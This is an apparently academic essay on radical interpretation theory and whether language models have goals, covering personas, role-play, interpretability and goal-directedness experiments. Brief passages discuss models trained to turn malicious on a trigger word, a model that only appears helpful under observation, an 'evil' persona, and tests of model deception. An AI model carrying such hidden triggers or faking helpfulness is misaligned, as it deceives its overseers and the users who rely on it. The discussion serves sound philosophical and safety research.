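Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that no existing theorem lets an interpreter work out an agent's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about her. They assume that there is a fact about what the agent believes and wants. If the physical facts determine it, those facts and the principles of interpretation must together rule out every wrong answer. The interpreter must also start from the physical facts alone, without knowing anything about the agent's mind or what her words mean.

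Their last premise is that the interpreter has to start with decision theory. He can't start with the principle of charity, which is to find beliefs that are reasonable given Karla's evidence, because he would already need to know what her evidence is and what she believed before she had it. So he needs a theorem that derives a single set of beliefs and desires from her behaviour. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each existing theorem allows several sets, requires preferences that no real person has, or requires information about Karla's mind.

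They begin with the theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory because they think Lewis and the philosopher Donald Davidson both relied on it. Its axioms are fairly weak, but preferences that satisfy them determine only the product of a proposition's probability and utility, not each factor separately. In their example, Karla considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. Suppose she would enjoy the snow more in London.

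| Interpretation | London: probability × utility | Copenhagen: probability × utility | Which does she think likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 | 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | Copenhagen |
| Second | 0.48 × 1.25 = 0.60 | 0.455 × 0.77 = 0.35 | London |

The second row comes from the first by a general formula. Let a proposition that is certain to be true have a utility of 0. If the probabilities P and utilities U represent Karla's preferences, then so do

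P′(X) = P(X)(1 + cU(X)) and U′(X) = U(X) / (1 + cU(X))

for any number c that keeps every probability positive. The table uses c = 0.3. Both interpretations rank all propositions in the same order, so they imply the same choices.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson claim that this can happen with any two logically independent propositions, unless Karla is nearly certain that they are false or nearly indifferent to them. This claim is too strong, because if she valued the two combinations equally, the formula would change both probabilities in the same proportion, so her preferences would determine which one she thought more likely. The range of c is also limited, because a large value would make the probability of a very bad outcome negative. But their argument requires only some cases in which the preferences leave a real belief open, and there are many such cases.

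They then consider three ways to strengthen the theory. One, Savage's, is to require much richer preferences. In his framework an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and Karla must have preferences among all such functions, including *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. Suppose she thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone. She must then rank an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough, but even two may be impossible.

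This requirement also blocks an obvious reply to the betting example. If Karla cares about the weather, Savage can treat a prize in the rain and a prize in the dry as separate consequences. But then she must rank an impossible act, one that gives her a prize in the rain on a dry day.

Savage's theory also requires the theorist to list the states, consequences and acts, and these lists may not match the way Karla sees her situation. Suppose she walks past an unlocked door that she believes is locked. A physical description of her options would include opening the door, so walking past would look like a preference for leaving it shut, even though she didn't think she could open it. The interpreter can't describe her options correctly without already knowing some of the beliefs he is trying to infer.

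James Joyce proposed in 1999 to add facts about which of any two propositions an agent is more confident of. If these facts have the right structure, only one of the probability functions that Jeffrey's theory leaves open fits them. But Joyce treats them as separate from preferences, so the interpreter can't get them from behaviour. Richard Bradley's 1998 solution is to include preferences between conditional statements. For example, Karla might rather learn "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" than "if dinner is beef, there will be beer". An experimenter can offer her a choice between the two meals, but it is hard to see how to offer her a choice between the two conditionals.

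Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the difficulty will recur with other decision theories, because the interpreter needs axioms weak enough for ordinary people to satisfy but strong enough to determine their beliefs. They don't claim to have ruled out every decision theory.

### Lewis's interpreter without the theorems

Elliott replies in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis never required preferences to determine beliefs and desires. Lewis added charity and naturalness because he expected many interpretations to fit. Elliott also rejects the demand that the interpreter discover Karl's options before his beliefs. The interpreter can work out beliefs, desires, options and experiences together, as we solve simultaneous equations.

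This answers the charge of circularity, but simultaneous equations can have more than one solution. The philosopher Robert Williams describes an *option-fatalist*, who is always certain that she can do only one thing, the thing she in fact does. Since it is her only option, it is trivially her best. No behaviour could refute this interpretation of an agent, just as none could refute the claim that a mouse wants to make exactly the turns it makes. Elliott expects the other principles to exclude it, because a person who started with reasonable beliefs and had a normal life would not become an option-fatalist. That is plausible but relies on a judgement about which starting beliefs are reasonable.

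Elliott also doubts that choices can supply the preferences that the theorems start from. Economists often say that a person prefers one option to another if he would choose it when only those two were available. Suppose Karl is cycling towards another cyclist in the same lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To reveal his preference between carrying on and stopping, we have to take away the option of changing lanes. If Karl doesn't know we have done this, he will still try to change lanes. If he finds out, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't change lanes either, and stop. He would then choose the option he had ranked last, because removing an option also changed his beliefs.

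Lewis's interpreter instead knows what Karl would do after any course of sensory experience. In the 2021 paper, Elliott argues that this isn't enough to recover Karl's preferences, because his behaviour at each moment shows at most which option he likes best. To learn how he ranks his third and fourth choices, we would need an experience from which he learned only that he would do one or the other, and no sequence of sights and sounds has exactly that content.

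Lewis's 1983 argument swapped the numbers assigned to worlds that match in all of Karl's evidence and behaviour. On Elliott's argument, fit also leaves open many of Karl's attitudes to his own possible behaviour. Elliott's defence of Lewis therefore makes the problem of fit worse, and more of Karl's attitudes have to be settled by the principle of charity.

### An exception hidden in a population

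Lewis later interpreted physical states across a whole kind, so one individual's odd behaviour need not change the interpretation of its states. Elliott shows in *Of Mice and Madmen* (2026) that this approach creates another problem.

Elliott describes a population of six mice, each with five neurons of two types, a and b. A mouse behaves in one of two ways, depending on which type most of its neurons are. Mouse psychology contains two mental states, which Elliott leaves abstract but we can call boldness and fear. Each typically causes one of the two behaviours: boldness makes a mouse explore, and fear makes it hide.

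| Neurons | Behaviour | Obvious grouping | A rival grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaaa | Explores | Bold | Bold |
| aaaab | Explores | Bold | Bold |
| aaabb | Explores | Bold | Afraid |
| aabbb | Hides | Afraid | Afraid |
| abbbb | Hides | Afraid | Afraid |
| bbbbb | Hides | Afraid | Bold |

Under Lewis's definition, a physical state counts as boldness if, with few exceptions, the mice in that state behave boldly. Elliott adds the converse, that with few exceptions the mice that behave boldly are in that state. If "few" means no more than one, the rival grouping meets both conditions. It classes one hiding mouse as bold and one exploring mouse as afraid, but each condition permits one exception. Sixteen groupings meet both conditions, and each mouse's label conflicts with its behaviour in four of them. So for each of the six mice, it is indeterminate whether it is bold or afraid.

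The same can happen in a large population. Suppose Lennie is in a brain state P that we identify with wanting fame, and George isn't. P′ is the state that covers George and everyone in P except Lennie. Whatever is typical of people in P is also typical of people in P′, because swapping one person for another makes almost no difference to what is typical of the group. Elliott compares this to swapping a New Yorker with a Los Angeles resident two feet taller or shorter, which would change the average height in Los Angeles by about 150 nanometres. Lewis's population is even larger, since it includes people who might have existed in worlds much like ours.

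If P′ fits as well as P, we can say that George wants fame and Lennie doesn't. We can repeat the exchange for any other person and any other mental state. Elliott concludes that Lewis's theory, as it stands, probably allows us to attribute any consistent set of beliefs and any desires to anyone.

This is a new kind of gerrymandering. Wanting fame is an ordinary desire, unlike "wanting queese", whose content is gerrymandered, but the brain state we identify with wanting fame has an arbitrary boundary. The list of exceptions for the mouse at junctions 7 and 13 improved the fit, whereas moving Lennie and George out of their natural groups makes it very slightly worse. This goes unnoticed because the score depends only on there being few exceptions, not on who they are. Even if Lennie's own behaviour completely contradicts the interpretation, he can be dismissed as an untypical human being.

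A penalty for length would help, because specifying two people out of eight billion takes about 66 bits. But Lewis's theory has no such penalty for physical states. Elliott considers two other changes.

One proposal is to prefer the scheme with the fewest exceptions. That selects the obvious grouping of the mice, but it also rules out real exceptions. A completely paralysed man can be in pain without flinching or crying out. A scheme that redefines the brain state of pain to exclude him has one fewer exception, so we would have to choose it and conclude that he is not in pain. Lewis had turned to kinds to allow for people like him.

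The other change is to prefer natural physical states. "Having mostly a-type neurons" is more natural than any description of the rival groupings, and a biologist would choose it. But people's brains may not be so uniform. After an injury, a region that normally serves one sense can come to serve another. Someone whose brain had reorganised this way might lack the most natural state that accompanies sight in most people, and a strict preference for natural states would then imply that this person doesn't really see.

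Elliott suggests balancing the two preferences, though that still requires an account of what makes one brain state more natural than another. He regards the problem as a detail for Lewis's followers to repair, not as a reason to abandon the theory. That seems right, but the repair brings in the trade-off between fit and simplicity that Lewis used in his account of laws and largely left out of his theory of minds.

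### What charity, naturalness and inner causes exclude

Williams raised a further problem for Lewis in 2016, known as the *bubble puzzle*. On a bubble interpretation, an agent gives very little probability to events outside its immediate surroundings and doesn't care about them. For example, Karl gives money to a distant famine charity every month, but he may scarcely believe in the famine and simply like the feeling of having given. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the puzzle as a different objection to interpretation by decision theory.

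In a 2018 paper and the book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams responds with a richer principle of charity, under which the interpreter chooses the beliefs and desires that make the agent respond as well as possible to the reasons it has. Besides being consistent, the beliefs must suit the evidence and the desires must be for things worth wanting. Karl has read about the famine for years and has good reason to believe it is real and to care about the people affected, so the principle counts against both the bubble interpretation and the one on which he wants someone to burn the money.

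The principle is less useful for choosing between two sensible interpretations. Someone with Karla's evidence might reasonably think snow slightly more likely in London than in Copenhagen, or slightly less likely. Hattiangadi has argued separately that Williams's principle leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined. Elliott adds that an interpreter should not aim to make people look as rational as possible, because it is part of folk psychology that people make mistakes. If Karl loses his temper and regrets it, the best interpretation may be that he acted badly by his own standards, even if a cleverer interpretation would give him a good reason.

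Requiring contents to be natural excludes grue and queese, but it can't settle the other cases. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that the rival probability functions for Karla need not differ in naturalness, since both concern snow, cities and careers, and 0.48 is no less natural a probability than 0.30. Naturalness also doesn't help with Lennie and George, because both schemes attribute the same desire for fame and differ only in who has it.

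Facts about inner causes can rule out some interpretations that behaviour alone leaves open. Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states, and if they are separate states, any belief could in principle occur with different desires. Elliott considers whether such recombinations would reveal more. We can test this with Karl's donation, where keeping the money is worth 5 to him. The last column gives the value of giving if we keep his beliefs the same but swap the values of the two outcomes.

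| Interpretation | Probability that the money feeds people | Value if it does | Value if someone burns it | Value of giving | Value of giving after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Doubtful but very generous | 0.5 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Swapped | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

All three interpretations explain why Karl gives. After the exchange, an ordinary Karl would keep his money, while a doubtful but very generous one would still give it, so an interpreter who knew how Karl's beliefs would combine with other values could tell these two apart. The swapped interpretation cannot be ruled out this way, because it only rearranges the numbers of the ordinary one, and the exchange affects both in the same way. Elliott finds that this is always true of such rearrangements. Other rival interpretations produce different expected values for at least some combination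 of beliefs and values, though not necessarily different choices.

The test also requires beliefs and desires to be separable in the brain. Lewis thought they probably are separable, but that folk psychology gives little guidance about how they divide.

Changes in values might rule out even a swapped interpretation. Suppose that people come to care more and more about anyone they believe loves them. An interpretation on which Karl believes someone loves him would then eventually predict different behaviour from one on which he doesn't, even if their predictions match at first. Elliott thinks people's basic values probably do not change systematically enough to remove the problem.

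## Whether language models have goals under these standards, 2024 to 2026

Karl's interpreter knows whose desires to look for, because Karl has one body, one brain and one life history. A language model has none of these. It is a program that takes text and gives a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A chatbot writes a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. Developers first train the model to predict huge quantities of existing text, then adjust it until its replies resemble those of a helpful assistant. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in this process has goals and, if so, what would have them.

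### The best theory of a chatbot's behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well enough. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models in a 2025 manuscript, *What does ChatGPT want?* According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, how good an explanation is on this view depends on its accuracy, power and tractability. An explanation is powerful if it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and tractable if those predictions are easy to work out.

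Accuracy roughly corresponds to fit, and power to strength. Tractability resembles simplicity, but a short hypothesis can still be hard to use. "It continues text as its training data would" is short, but hardly anyone could use it to predict how a chatbot will answer a question about tax. "It wants to help, and it believes the user lives in France" is about as short, and it readily suggests an answer.

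In a comment on an essay by the blogger pauldfr, Goldstein compares desires to tectonic plates. He argues that plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, and that beliefs and desires likewise exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour. On his view, they need no structured representations inside the system. He and Lederman call this *objective interpretationism* because it treats such desires as real and not merely "as if". pauldfr replied that geologists infer plates as causes of what they observe. This objection is fair, since a theory of plates includes claims about what lies underground, and measurements there could refute it. Supply and demand might be a closer parallel, because economists use them to explain prices without locating them anywhere.

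There must also be a reason to prefer the best theory to its gerrymandered rivals. "It wants to help until the end of the year and to harm people afterwards" fits every conversation so far as well as "it wants to help", and is nearly as tractable. Nobody has reason to expect a mouse to change like this at junction 21, but people can build such a change into a language model. Beckmann and Butlin cite models that researchers trained to turn malicious when a trigger word appeared. The hypothesis with the exception is true of these models, and an observer who gave all such switches a negligible prior would misjudge them. The best evidence of the exception is the training data rather than ordinary conversations.

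Interpretationism also offers a solution to a puzzle about names. A chatbot that sketches a floor plan may call one room "the Heron Room" and go on using the name correctly. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. If suitable behaviour is enough for having intentions, as interpretationism holds, the chatbot can have this one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models' words mean nothing because meaning requires certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the outputs can be meaningful and true, and appeals to the intentions behind a model's design. The puzzle therefore supports interpretationism only for people who are sure that the new names mean something and who reject other explanations of how they do.

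### Quasi-desires and stricter requirements

Many philosophers think that desire requires more than interpretable behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by introducing the term *quasi-desire*. A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour can be interpreted as desiring it, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Whether quasi-desires are real desires remains an open question. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers admitting that even simple systems can have quasi-desires. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which quasi-desires to cover the apartment.

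Deciding whether a chatbot quasi-wants to help or to flatter requires the same standards as deciding what it really wants. An "appropriate scheme" must still exclude gerrymandered hypotheses, such as that a vacuum cleaner quasi-wants to cover the apartment only until Tuesday.

Goldstein and Levinstein examine two further requirements, internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that models meet the first because their internal states carry information about the world, affect their output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selective process, namely training. One example is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an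 error rate of 1.7%. This is strong evidence that the model represented the board, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted to win, wanted to lose or wanted anything at all.

So the second requirement matters more for goals. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

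As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) argues that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires because it can answer questions and make suggestions. An opponent would reject that starting point because a chatbot produces strings of tokens, the counterpart of Karl's bare bodily movements, and calling one of them a "suggestion" already interprets it.

How much a system can do also affects how well we can test a hypothesis about its goals. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) points out that a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, and holds that we need less caution about the word "belief" as systems acquire cameras and robot arms. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer life and a lasting memory could do the same for "desire". That seems right by the standard of strength, because a hypothesis about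 a goal has many more chances to fail if it has to predict actions over weeks rather than a single reply.

### Model, persona or conversation

Before assessing a proposed goal, an observer has to decide whose behaviour it should explain. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates. The *model* is the abstract function that the program's design and weights define. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever computers run it. A *thread* is the whole conversation, even if the company switches to another model partway through. A *persona* is a stable character, with broadly coherent values, that a model can adopt in many conversations. Individual computers are poor candidates because each may handle many conversations at once, and a conversation may move between them.

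An example shows how the choice affects the scores. Suppose a model has 100 conversations of ten replies each, and every reply either helps or thwarts the user. In 90 conversations, nine replies in ten help. In the other ten conversations, the model has slipped into a malicious character and only one reply in ten helps.

| What has the goal | Bits to state | Misfit in bits | Total | Chance that the first reply in a new conversation helps | Chance that the third reply helps after two that thwart |
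|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, which wants to help and succeeds 80% of the time | 4 | 682 | 686 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two personas, one helpful (90% of conversations) and one malicious (10%), each 90% reliable | 53 | 469 | 522 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Each conversation separately, with either goal equally likely and 90% reliability | 103 | 469 | 572 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The single goal is the shortest hypothesis, but it fits much worse than the others. It treats the 180 bad replies as scattered slips, so it still predicts a helpful reply after two that thwart the user. A separate goal for each conversation fits as well as personas do, but stating those goals takes one bit per conversation, and the list doesn't predict anything about the next conversation. The persona hypothesis takes only 47 bits to specify which persona is active in each conversation, because it treats the helpful one as the default.

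Goldstein nevertheless thinks that each conversation is roughly its own agent, and that the search for one set of desires for the whole model is misguided. His view need not have the weakness in the last row. Beckmann and Butlin report that he and Lederman think all these agents want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that each also has goals that come from its prompt, the text it has been given. This theory describes a kind of agent, so it covers conversations that haven't started yet, just as a theory of mice covers mice that haven't been born. But an observer must work out the extra goals from the prompt before seeing the reply. Otherwise the observer could choose goals to fit any reply, as with the list of exceptions for junctions 7 and 13.

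Beckmann and Butlin object that this framework misses some of what models do. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that an AI entity, which he calls "Aura", emerged from their conversations. A model can come to behave like Aura without being told to, and its apparent beliefs and desires then differ from the assistant's. A theory that includes an Aura persona would predict this behaviour better.

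It would also be more complicated, so the gain depends on how many personas a theory needs. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Christina Lu and colleagues in which three models played 275 characters each. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in internal activity, which suggests that the theory could be fairly compact. The evidence that characters fall into distinct groups is more limited, and Beckmann and Butlin find partial support for three: the assistant, an "evil" persona and Aura. If characters instead vary continuously, any line between two personas is arbitrary, and a hypothesis that relies on such lines is gerrymandered.

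A persona can also change partway through a conversation. Suppose five replies help the user and the next five thwart them. If the helpful persona, with 90% reliability, is active throughout, the misfit is 17.4 bits. If the persona changes after the fifth reply, the misfit is 1.5 bits. Stating the change takes about 4.2 more, so it is worth including. Unlike a switch just after the record ends, this change affects the recorded behaviour.

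### Who owns the goal

The persona hypothesis in the table could describe two recurring minds or a hundred short-lived minds of two types. Each reply has the same probability under both descriptions. Simplicity, strength and fit can therefore support attributing a repertoire of goals without determining which minds have them. Beckmann and Butlin look at how the parts of a conversation are connected for further reasons to choose between such descriptions.

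Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the shared weights link one step of a conversation to the next, and that the lasting character we seem to talk to is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) call people who hold such views illusionists about characters. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers with the example of an online shopping cart. Many computers around the world maintain the cart between them, but it is still one real cart, and we can put things in it and find them there later.

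Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also reuses stored results from earlier tokens, and that these can include something like an intention. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have read the transcript but might have ended the line on "habit" instead. The aim of ending on "rabbit" therefore belonged to the virtual instance. Chalmers prefers to treat the thread, which survives the switch, as the owner. Here the choice of owner does affect predictions, because a goal that belonged to the thread should normally survive a change of model.

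The choice is harder when the model stays the same and the persona changes. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually say he remained the same person. But a user who loses an account and then coaxes the persona Aura back in a new conversation may feel that the same Aura has returned, though it remembers nothing. If it is the same Aura, a single mind could hold opposite beliefs in two conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether the mind is the virtual instance, the part of it in which one persona is active, or the persona wherever it appears in a given model. The answer affects who could be harmed or held responsible, but makes little difference to predicting the next reply.

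### Role-play as a rival explanation

Perhaps the model has no goals and only plays characters that do. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed this way of speaking so that people could use everyday psychological terms without attributing human traits to the program. They imagine a chatbot instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth. We can say the character intends to deceive the customer without saying the model does, just as we can say Hamlet intends to kill Claudius without saying the actor does.

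Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* distinguishes three views of this type and contrasts them with the "stochastic parrot" view, which posits no characters. We can treat these four views as competing theories of the same behaviour.

| View | What explains the replies | How much it covers | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | Patterns of words in the training text | All behaviour | Attributing desires doesn't help to predict replies |
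| Simulator | Next-token prediction, which produces characters | All behaviour | Replies depend on the character that the text suggests |
| Persona selection | Internal representations of characters, among which training favours the assistant | Undecided | Researchers can find these representations and change behaviour through them |
| Situational role-play | A role in some situations, the model's own goals in others | Some behaviour | The conduct stops when the user ends the fiction |

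The general idea of role-play rules out very little. Berger and Dung point out that it can explain both a lie and an honest answer, depending on whether the supposed character is honest. An observer who picks the character after reading the reply can always make the explanation fit, but can't use it to predict anything. Berger and Dung therefore ask defenders of role-play to specify which characters appear in which situations, and why.

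A detailed role-play theory can instead be needlessly complex. "It plays an assistant who wants to help" contains all of "it wants to help", plus a clause about playing. If the model never drops the role, the extra clause adds no predictions, so simplicity favours leaving it out. Chalmers similarly concludes, without measuring simplicity, that a system that always behaves as the character would has the character's quasi-desires and isn't just pretending to have them. The clause becomes useful if the model regularly changes roles, because a single mechanism for playing characters can then replace many unrelated facts about the model. Berger and Dung note that nobody has said how persistent a role can be before it stops being a role.

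Tests have been proposed to distinguish whether a model deceives people because it wants something or because it is playing a character. If it wants something, it should deceive more when more is at stake. If it is playing a character, the deception should depend more on cues about the character and on how common such characters were in the training text. Researchers could also remove all text by characters of that type, train a new model, and see whether the behaviour remains. A defender of role-play can reply that the character also cares about the stakes, so the recommended test varies the stakes and the cues together.

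The distinction matters in practice because an agent that wants as much money as possible has a reason to use extreme means. A model playing such an agent may stop where the characters in its training text would have stopped, and most people don't pursue a single aim without limit. But a model playing a character who uses extreme means could do as much damage as an agent that wants the money.

### Instability and over-attribution

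Congdon thinks models' behaviour changes too easily for talk of quasi-beliefs to be useful. If a user tells a chatbot to play a villain, its apparent beliefs and desires reverse at once. If a user tells it to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, it more or less stops behaving like a conversational partner. Congdon concludes that such states are predictions about a context, not parts of a psychology.

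Chalmers answers that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to work, and that current models have one. So a model may have many quasi-beliefs but lack them on topics where its answers conflict. The example of the 100 conversations partly supports this answer. If a model's goal reverses with the prompt, that is strong evidence against the model having a single goal, and hardly any evidence against a theory that matches prompts to personas. But if every surprising conversation required another persona, the theory would come to resemble the last row of the table and lose its advantage.

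DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, accepts that we can tell coherent stories about what models want, but objects to the vocabulary. DeVita argues that words such as "desire" refer to states of living brains, so applying them to a program suggests that it has the same kind of states. Talking of "quasi-desires" instead avoids this suggestion but explains little, and may cause us to miss states that have no human counterpart. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more permissive. It holds that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots is a reasonable guide unless something counts against it, but that we should be more cautious about attributing consciousness.

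DeVita proposes the term "D-state" in place of "desire". A system in this state combines a query with its stored information, ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal, and produces the highest-ranked one. To infer the system's goal, we still need a standard for choosing among rankings, because for any output there is some ranking that puts it first, just as there is a reward function on which a mouse wants to make exactly the turns it makes.

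### Evidence from inside the model

Engineers can read every number in a language model, which no one can do with a brain. In another paper that DeVita quotes, Chalmers proposes using this access for *propositional interpretability*, which means working out a system's attitudes from its structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, together with facts about its environment. Researchers would have to identify whole propositions, because a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They would also have to work out whether the model wants the proposition to be true, believes it or merely supposes it.

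This resembles Lewis's problem about Karl, with a computer in Karl's place, so we still need principles for interpreting the physical facts. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) hold that research on models' internals also has to rest on behaviour. They ask which features an internal representation must have to count as a belief.

An experiment by Oscar Gilg and colleagues helps to show why behaviour is needed. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the assistant, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, while in the evil persona it is strong for phishing. Without seeing any of the model's choices, we could not have told whether the pattern marked liking or disliking, because the measurements would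 be the same either way. The same ambiguity arises with the mouse that hates cheese and chooses backwards. The model's choices resolve it if we assume that the model tends to choose what it likes.

Berger and Dung suggest checking whether the internal states that look like desires change with the character a model plays. If all of them do, as this one did, that supports the view that the desires belong to the characters. If some stay the same under every character, that counts against the theory that everything a model does is role-play. Such internal evidence may settle what behaviour can leave open, since two models could write the same replies but differ in whether these states change.

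The existing criteria for internal states fit beliefs better than goals. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A desire can't be accurate, because it doesn't describe how things are. Use carries over most directly, since an internal state is a poor candidate for a desire if changing it doesn't change what the model does, but testing that also requires observing behaviour.

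### Charity towards a system trained on human text

Lewis's principle of charity, which excluded perverse desires in Karl's case, depends on a judgement about what someone with Karl's life could reasonably want. DeVita argues that our ability to infer mental states probably evolved for use on creatures with brains like ours, so a chatbot triggering it is no evidence that the chatbot has a mind. If that is right, our judgement about what is reasonable to want may be just as unreliable when we apply it to chatbots.

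Training on human text gives some basis for interpreting language models charitably. To predict what people write, a model has to learn what people in various situations tend to want. On the persona selection view, we can predict a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the assistant, a roughly human character, would do. If so, it is reasonable to start by presuming that this character has desires people can understand.

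Attributing our own attitudes to the model would still be a mistake. Berger and Dung cite a model that, when asked what made it anxious, described its racing heart and sweating palms at the thought of public speaking. Charity in Lewis's sense works better because it considers the speaker's life as well as its words. A program without a heart has no reason to believe that its heart is racing, so the charitable interpretation is that it produced a human description rather than reported a belief about itself.

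Basic desires are harder to infer in models than in people. Lewis could rule out a basic desire for a saucer of mud because Karl is human, but nothing comparable limits what a model might prefer. DeVita mentions research in which models chose images of high-frequency static over other images. A basic desire for static would be almost as strange in a person as a desire for mud, but it may be the best explanation of the models' choices.

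Instead of relying on human nature, we could presume that a system wants what its developers trained it to want. This would often predict well, because training shapes behaviour, but we couldn't use it to find out whether the training worked. A model that had learned to help people and one that had learned to appear helpful might give the same replies under observation, and a charitable interpreter would conclude that both want to help.

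## Tests of goal attribution on AI systems, 2025 and 2026

Two models that give the same replies under observation may act differently once conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an agent's choices in a familiar environment imply about its choices in a changed one. They make the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent always takes the action it expects to do best and is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar environment. The observer also knows what the agent is trying to maximise and can watch it for as long as they like, but doesn't know the agent's *world model*, its picture of what causes what.

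### A medical AI with a known goal

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The table shows the outcomes for all the patients on each treatment.

| | Good blood pressure, recovers | Good blood pressure, doesn't recover | Poor blood pressure, recovers | Poor blood pressure, doesn't recover |
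|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Now suppose a hospital uses the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table doesn't show which treatment would work better for them. Everyone with good blood pressure recovered on treatment 1, but three patients in five had poor blood pressure, and they may differ from the others in hidden ways that affect how they would respond. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that both match the table exactly. In one, treatment 1 would cure 80% of the patients on the second drug and treatment 0 would cure 20%, while in the other the figures are 40% and 80%. The observer can't tell which model the system has, so can't predict which treatment it would choose.

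We can put limits on what the system might expect. Let z be the condition that the change imposes on everyone, here good blood pressure, and let R be the recovery rate the system expects from treatment d after the change. Then

P_d(z and recovers) ≤ R ≤ P_d(z and recovers) + 1 − P_d(z)

The lower limit assumes that none of the patients who had poor blood pressure would recover, and the upper limit assumes that they all would. The range is 40% to 100% for treatment 1 and 20% to 80% for treatment 0. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its upper limit is below another treatment's lower limit. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

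The limits are more useful when the change is small. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and that 80% of those on treatment 1 both had good blood pressure and recovered, compared with 30% of those on treatment 0. The ranges would be 80% to 90% and 30% to 40%, so the system would certainly choose treatment 1. But if the treatments don't affect blood pressure and at most half the patients had good blood pressure, the ranges always overlap and the observer can't rule out either treatment. As the imposed condition becomes rarer in the record, the ranges approach 0% to 100%.

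The extreme case is a junction the mouse has never reached. Even if we know the mouse wants cheese, it may believe that all cheese after junction 20 is poisoned. This is the switch hypothesis again, with a strange belief in place of a strange desire.

Better fit can't remove this limit on strength, because both world models give the medical record the same probability. Recording more patients would make the percentages more accurate without narrowing the ranges. "It wants patients to recover" implies little about what the system will do in a new environment until we add its beliefs. A preference for simplicity would help, because the simplest model that matches the table ignores hidden differences between patients and favours treatment 1. But the observer needs the system's own world model, which may not be the simplest.

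Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI system believes its own decisions are fair or harmful. This matters when people ask whether a system that did harm knew its decision was harmful.

### A language model looking for a square

An experimenter can avoid these limits by changing the environment and watching how the agent responds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave the model a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. They therefore tested how well it pursued an assigned goal rather than which goals it already had.

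The experiment used 300 grids, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, with ten runs on each. The three measures were how often the model made one of the best possible moves, how random its moves were, and how far its mixture of moves differed from a perfect player's. All three got worse as the grids grew larger and the walls denser.

The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. If the model had a bias toward moving right or toward one corner, these changes should have affected its performance, but none of the measures changed significantly. This is good evidence against goals that depend on a direction or location, which an observer could not have ruled out from a single maze in its original form.

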